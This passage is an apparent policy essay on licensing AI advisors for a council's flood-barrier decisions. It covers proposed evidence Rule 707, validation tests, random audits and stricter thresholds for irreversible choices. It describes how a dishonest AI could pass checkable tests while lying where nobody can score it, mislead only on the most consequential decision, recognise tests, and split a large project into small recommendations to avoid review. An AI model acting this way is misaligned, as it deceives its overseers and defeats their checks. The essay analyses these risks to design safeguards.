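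Objections to the original proposal would also apply to a council's licence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes fears that the proposal would burden routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, and that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. Similarly, a large developer could afford a validation study that a small one couldn't, even if the small developer's system was better.

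Rule 707 isn't in force, and it may never be. In May 2025 the committee voted eight to one to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting. A year later, after public comments, it revised the text but decided not to publish the new version until it had heard from technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The experts met the committee on 15 October 2026 and struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software output, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's whole AI project.

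For the flood barrier, a licence of this kind might let an AI system give forecasts the council can't check if an independent body had tested it on enough similar rivers. If the system made no mistakes in 300 independent tests, the council could be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such questions was below 1 per cent. The licence should name the task, because accurate flood forecasts are not evidence that a system can choose well between barriers. It should also state the test conditions and lapse when the developer changes the system.

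### Why a good record may not carry over

The greatest weakness of such a licence is that the tests can use only questions whose answers someone knows or will learn. Christiano describes two ways a system could do well on them. It could work out the true answer and report it, or it could work out which answer would look right to whoever is checking. These two policies can give the same answers to checkable questions and differ only on questions where nobody can score the answers.

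If an honest system and a dishonest one are equally likely to pass every test, a perfect record is no evidence of honesty. A council that initially saw a 22 per cent chance that a system was dishonest would have no reason to change that estimate after a thousand perfect scores. The tests would be useful for weeding out incompetent systems, but not for detecting dishonesty, which is the danger the rule is meant to address.

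An honest system can also be wrong about events more extreme than any in its record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from a weather model's training data and then tested it on storms of the highest category. It predicted much weaker storms than the ones that occurred. Step 21 of the council's argument concerns a flood larger than any on record, so a system with thousands of good forecasts of ordinary floods could make the same kind of mistake. Testing it on other rivers that have had extreme floods would be more informative than running many more tests on rivers that haven't.

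The tester can narrow the gap by hiding which questions are checkable. A hydrologist might withhold a private set of river readings and ask the system about those years, or the council might record forecasts today and score them a decade later. Goldman observes that time can turn an expert claim into one a novice can verify. Someone who couldn't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted date. If the system can't tell which answers will be checked, it has a reason to answer every question as though someone will check, though a very capable system might still recognise the tests.

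Random audits work in a similar way for advice that is uncheckable only because the check costs too much. Suppose the council pays for a full investigation of 5 per cent of such recommendations, and an investigation always exposes a false one. A system that misled the council in all 60 uncheckable cases would have about a 95 per cent chance of being caught. If it misled the council only once, the chance would be 5 per cent. Audits therefore do little against a system that misleads the council only on the decision that matters most, and they can't cover recommendations that nobody could verify at any price.

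### Stricter rules for irreversible decisions

One answer is to make the exceptions depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an AI system with a good record warns that the river will flood the coast road tonight but can't give grounds that anyone could verify in time. Closing the road for the night would cost the town €20,000 and, if the road flooded, would prevent €2 million of harm to traffic. The council should then close the road if the warning raises the chance of a flood above 1 per cent, even though it can't verify the warning first.

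The €40 million barrier is different because the council can't get the money back. It will also face few decisions of that size, so good advice on other decisions can't make up for one disastrous lie. A sensible rule might let a licensed system give uncheckable advice about road closures and extra inspections but require a full check before the council commits to a new barrier. The council could still use an uncheckable warning as a reason to look for evidence. If the system warns that the foundations are failing, the town can pay divers to examine them.

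The drafter must define "irreversible" carefully. Patching the barrier leaves the council free to replace it later, but a flood in the meantime could kill people. A rule that demanded proof only from those who wanted to replace the barrier would treat delay as harmless. Advice to wait should meet the same standard if waiting could have irreversible consequences.

A dishonest system could also divide a large decision into small ones. It might recommend a cheap survey, then a design contract, then the purchase of some land, until the council had spent so much that replacement seemed inevitable. Each recommendation alone would qualify for the looser rule. The limit should therefore apply to the total cost of everything the council does on uncheckable advice about the same project. Once the council reaches that limit, the system should have to make a case that someone can check.
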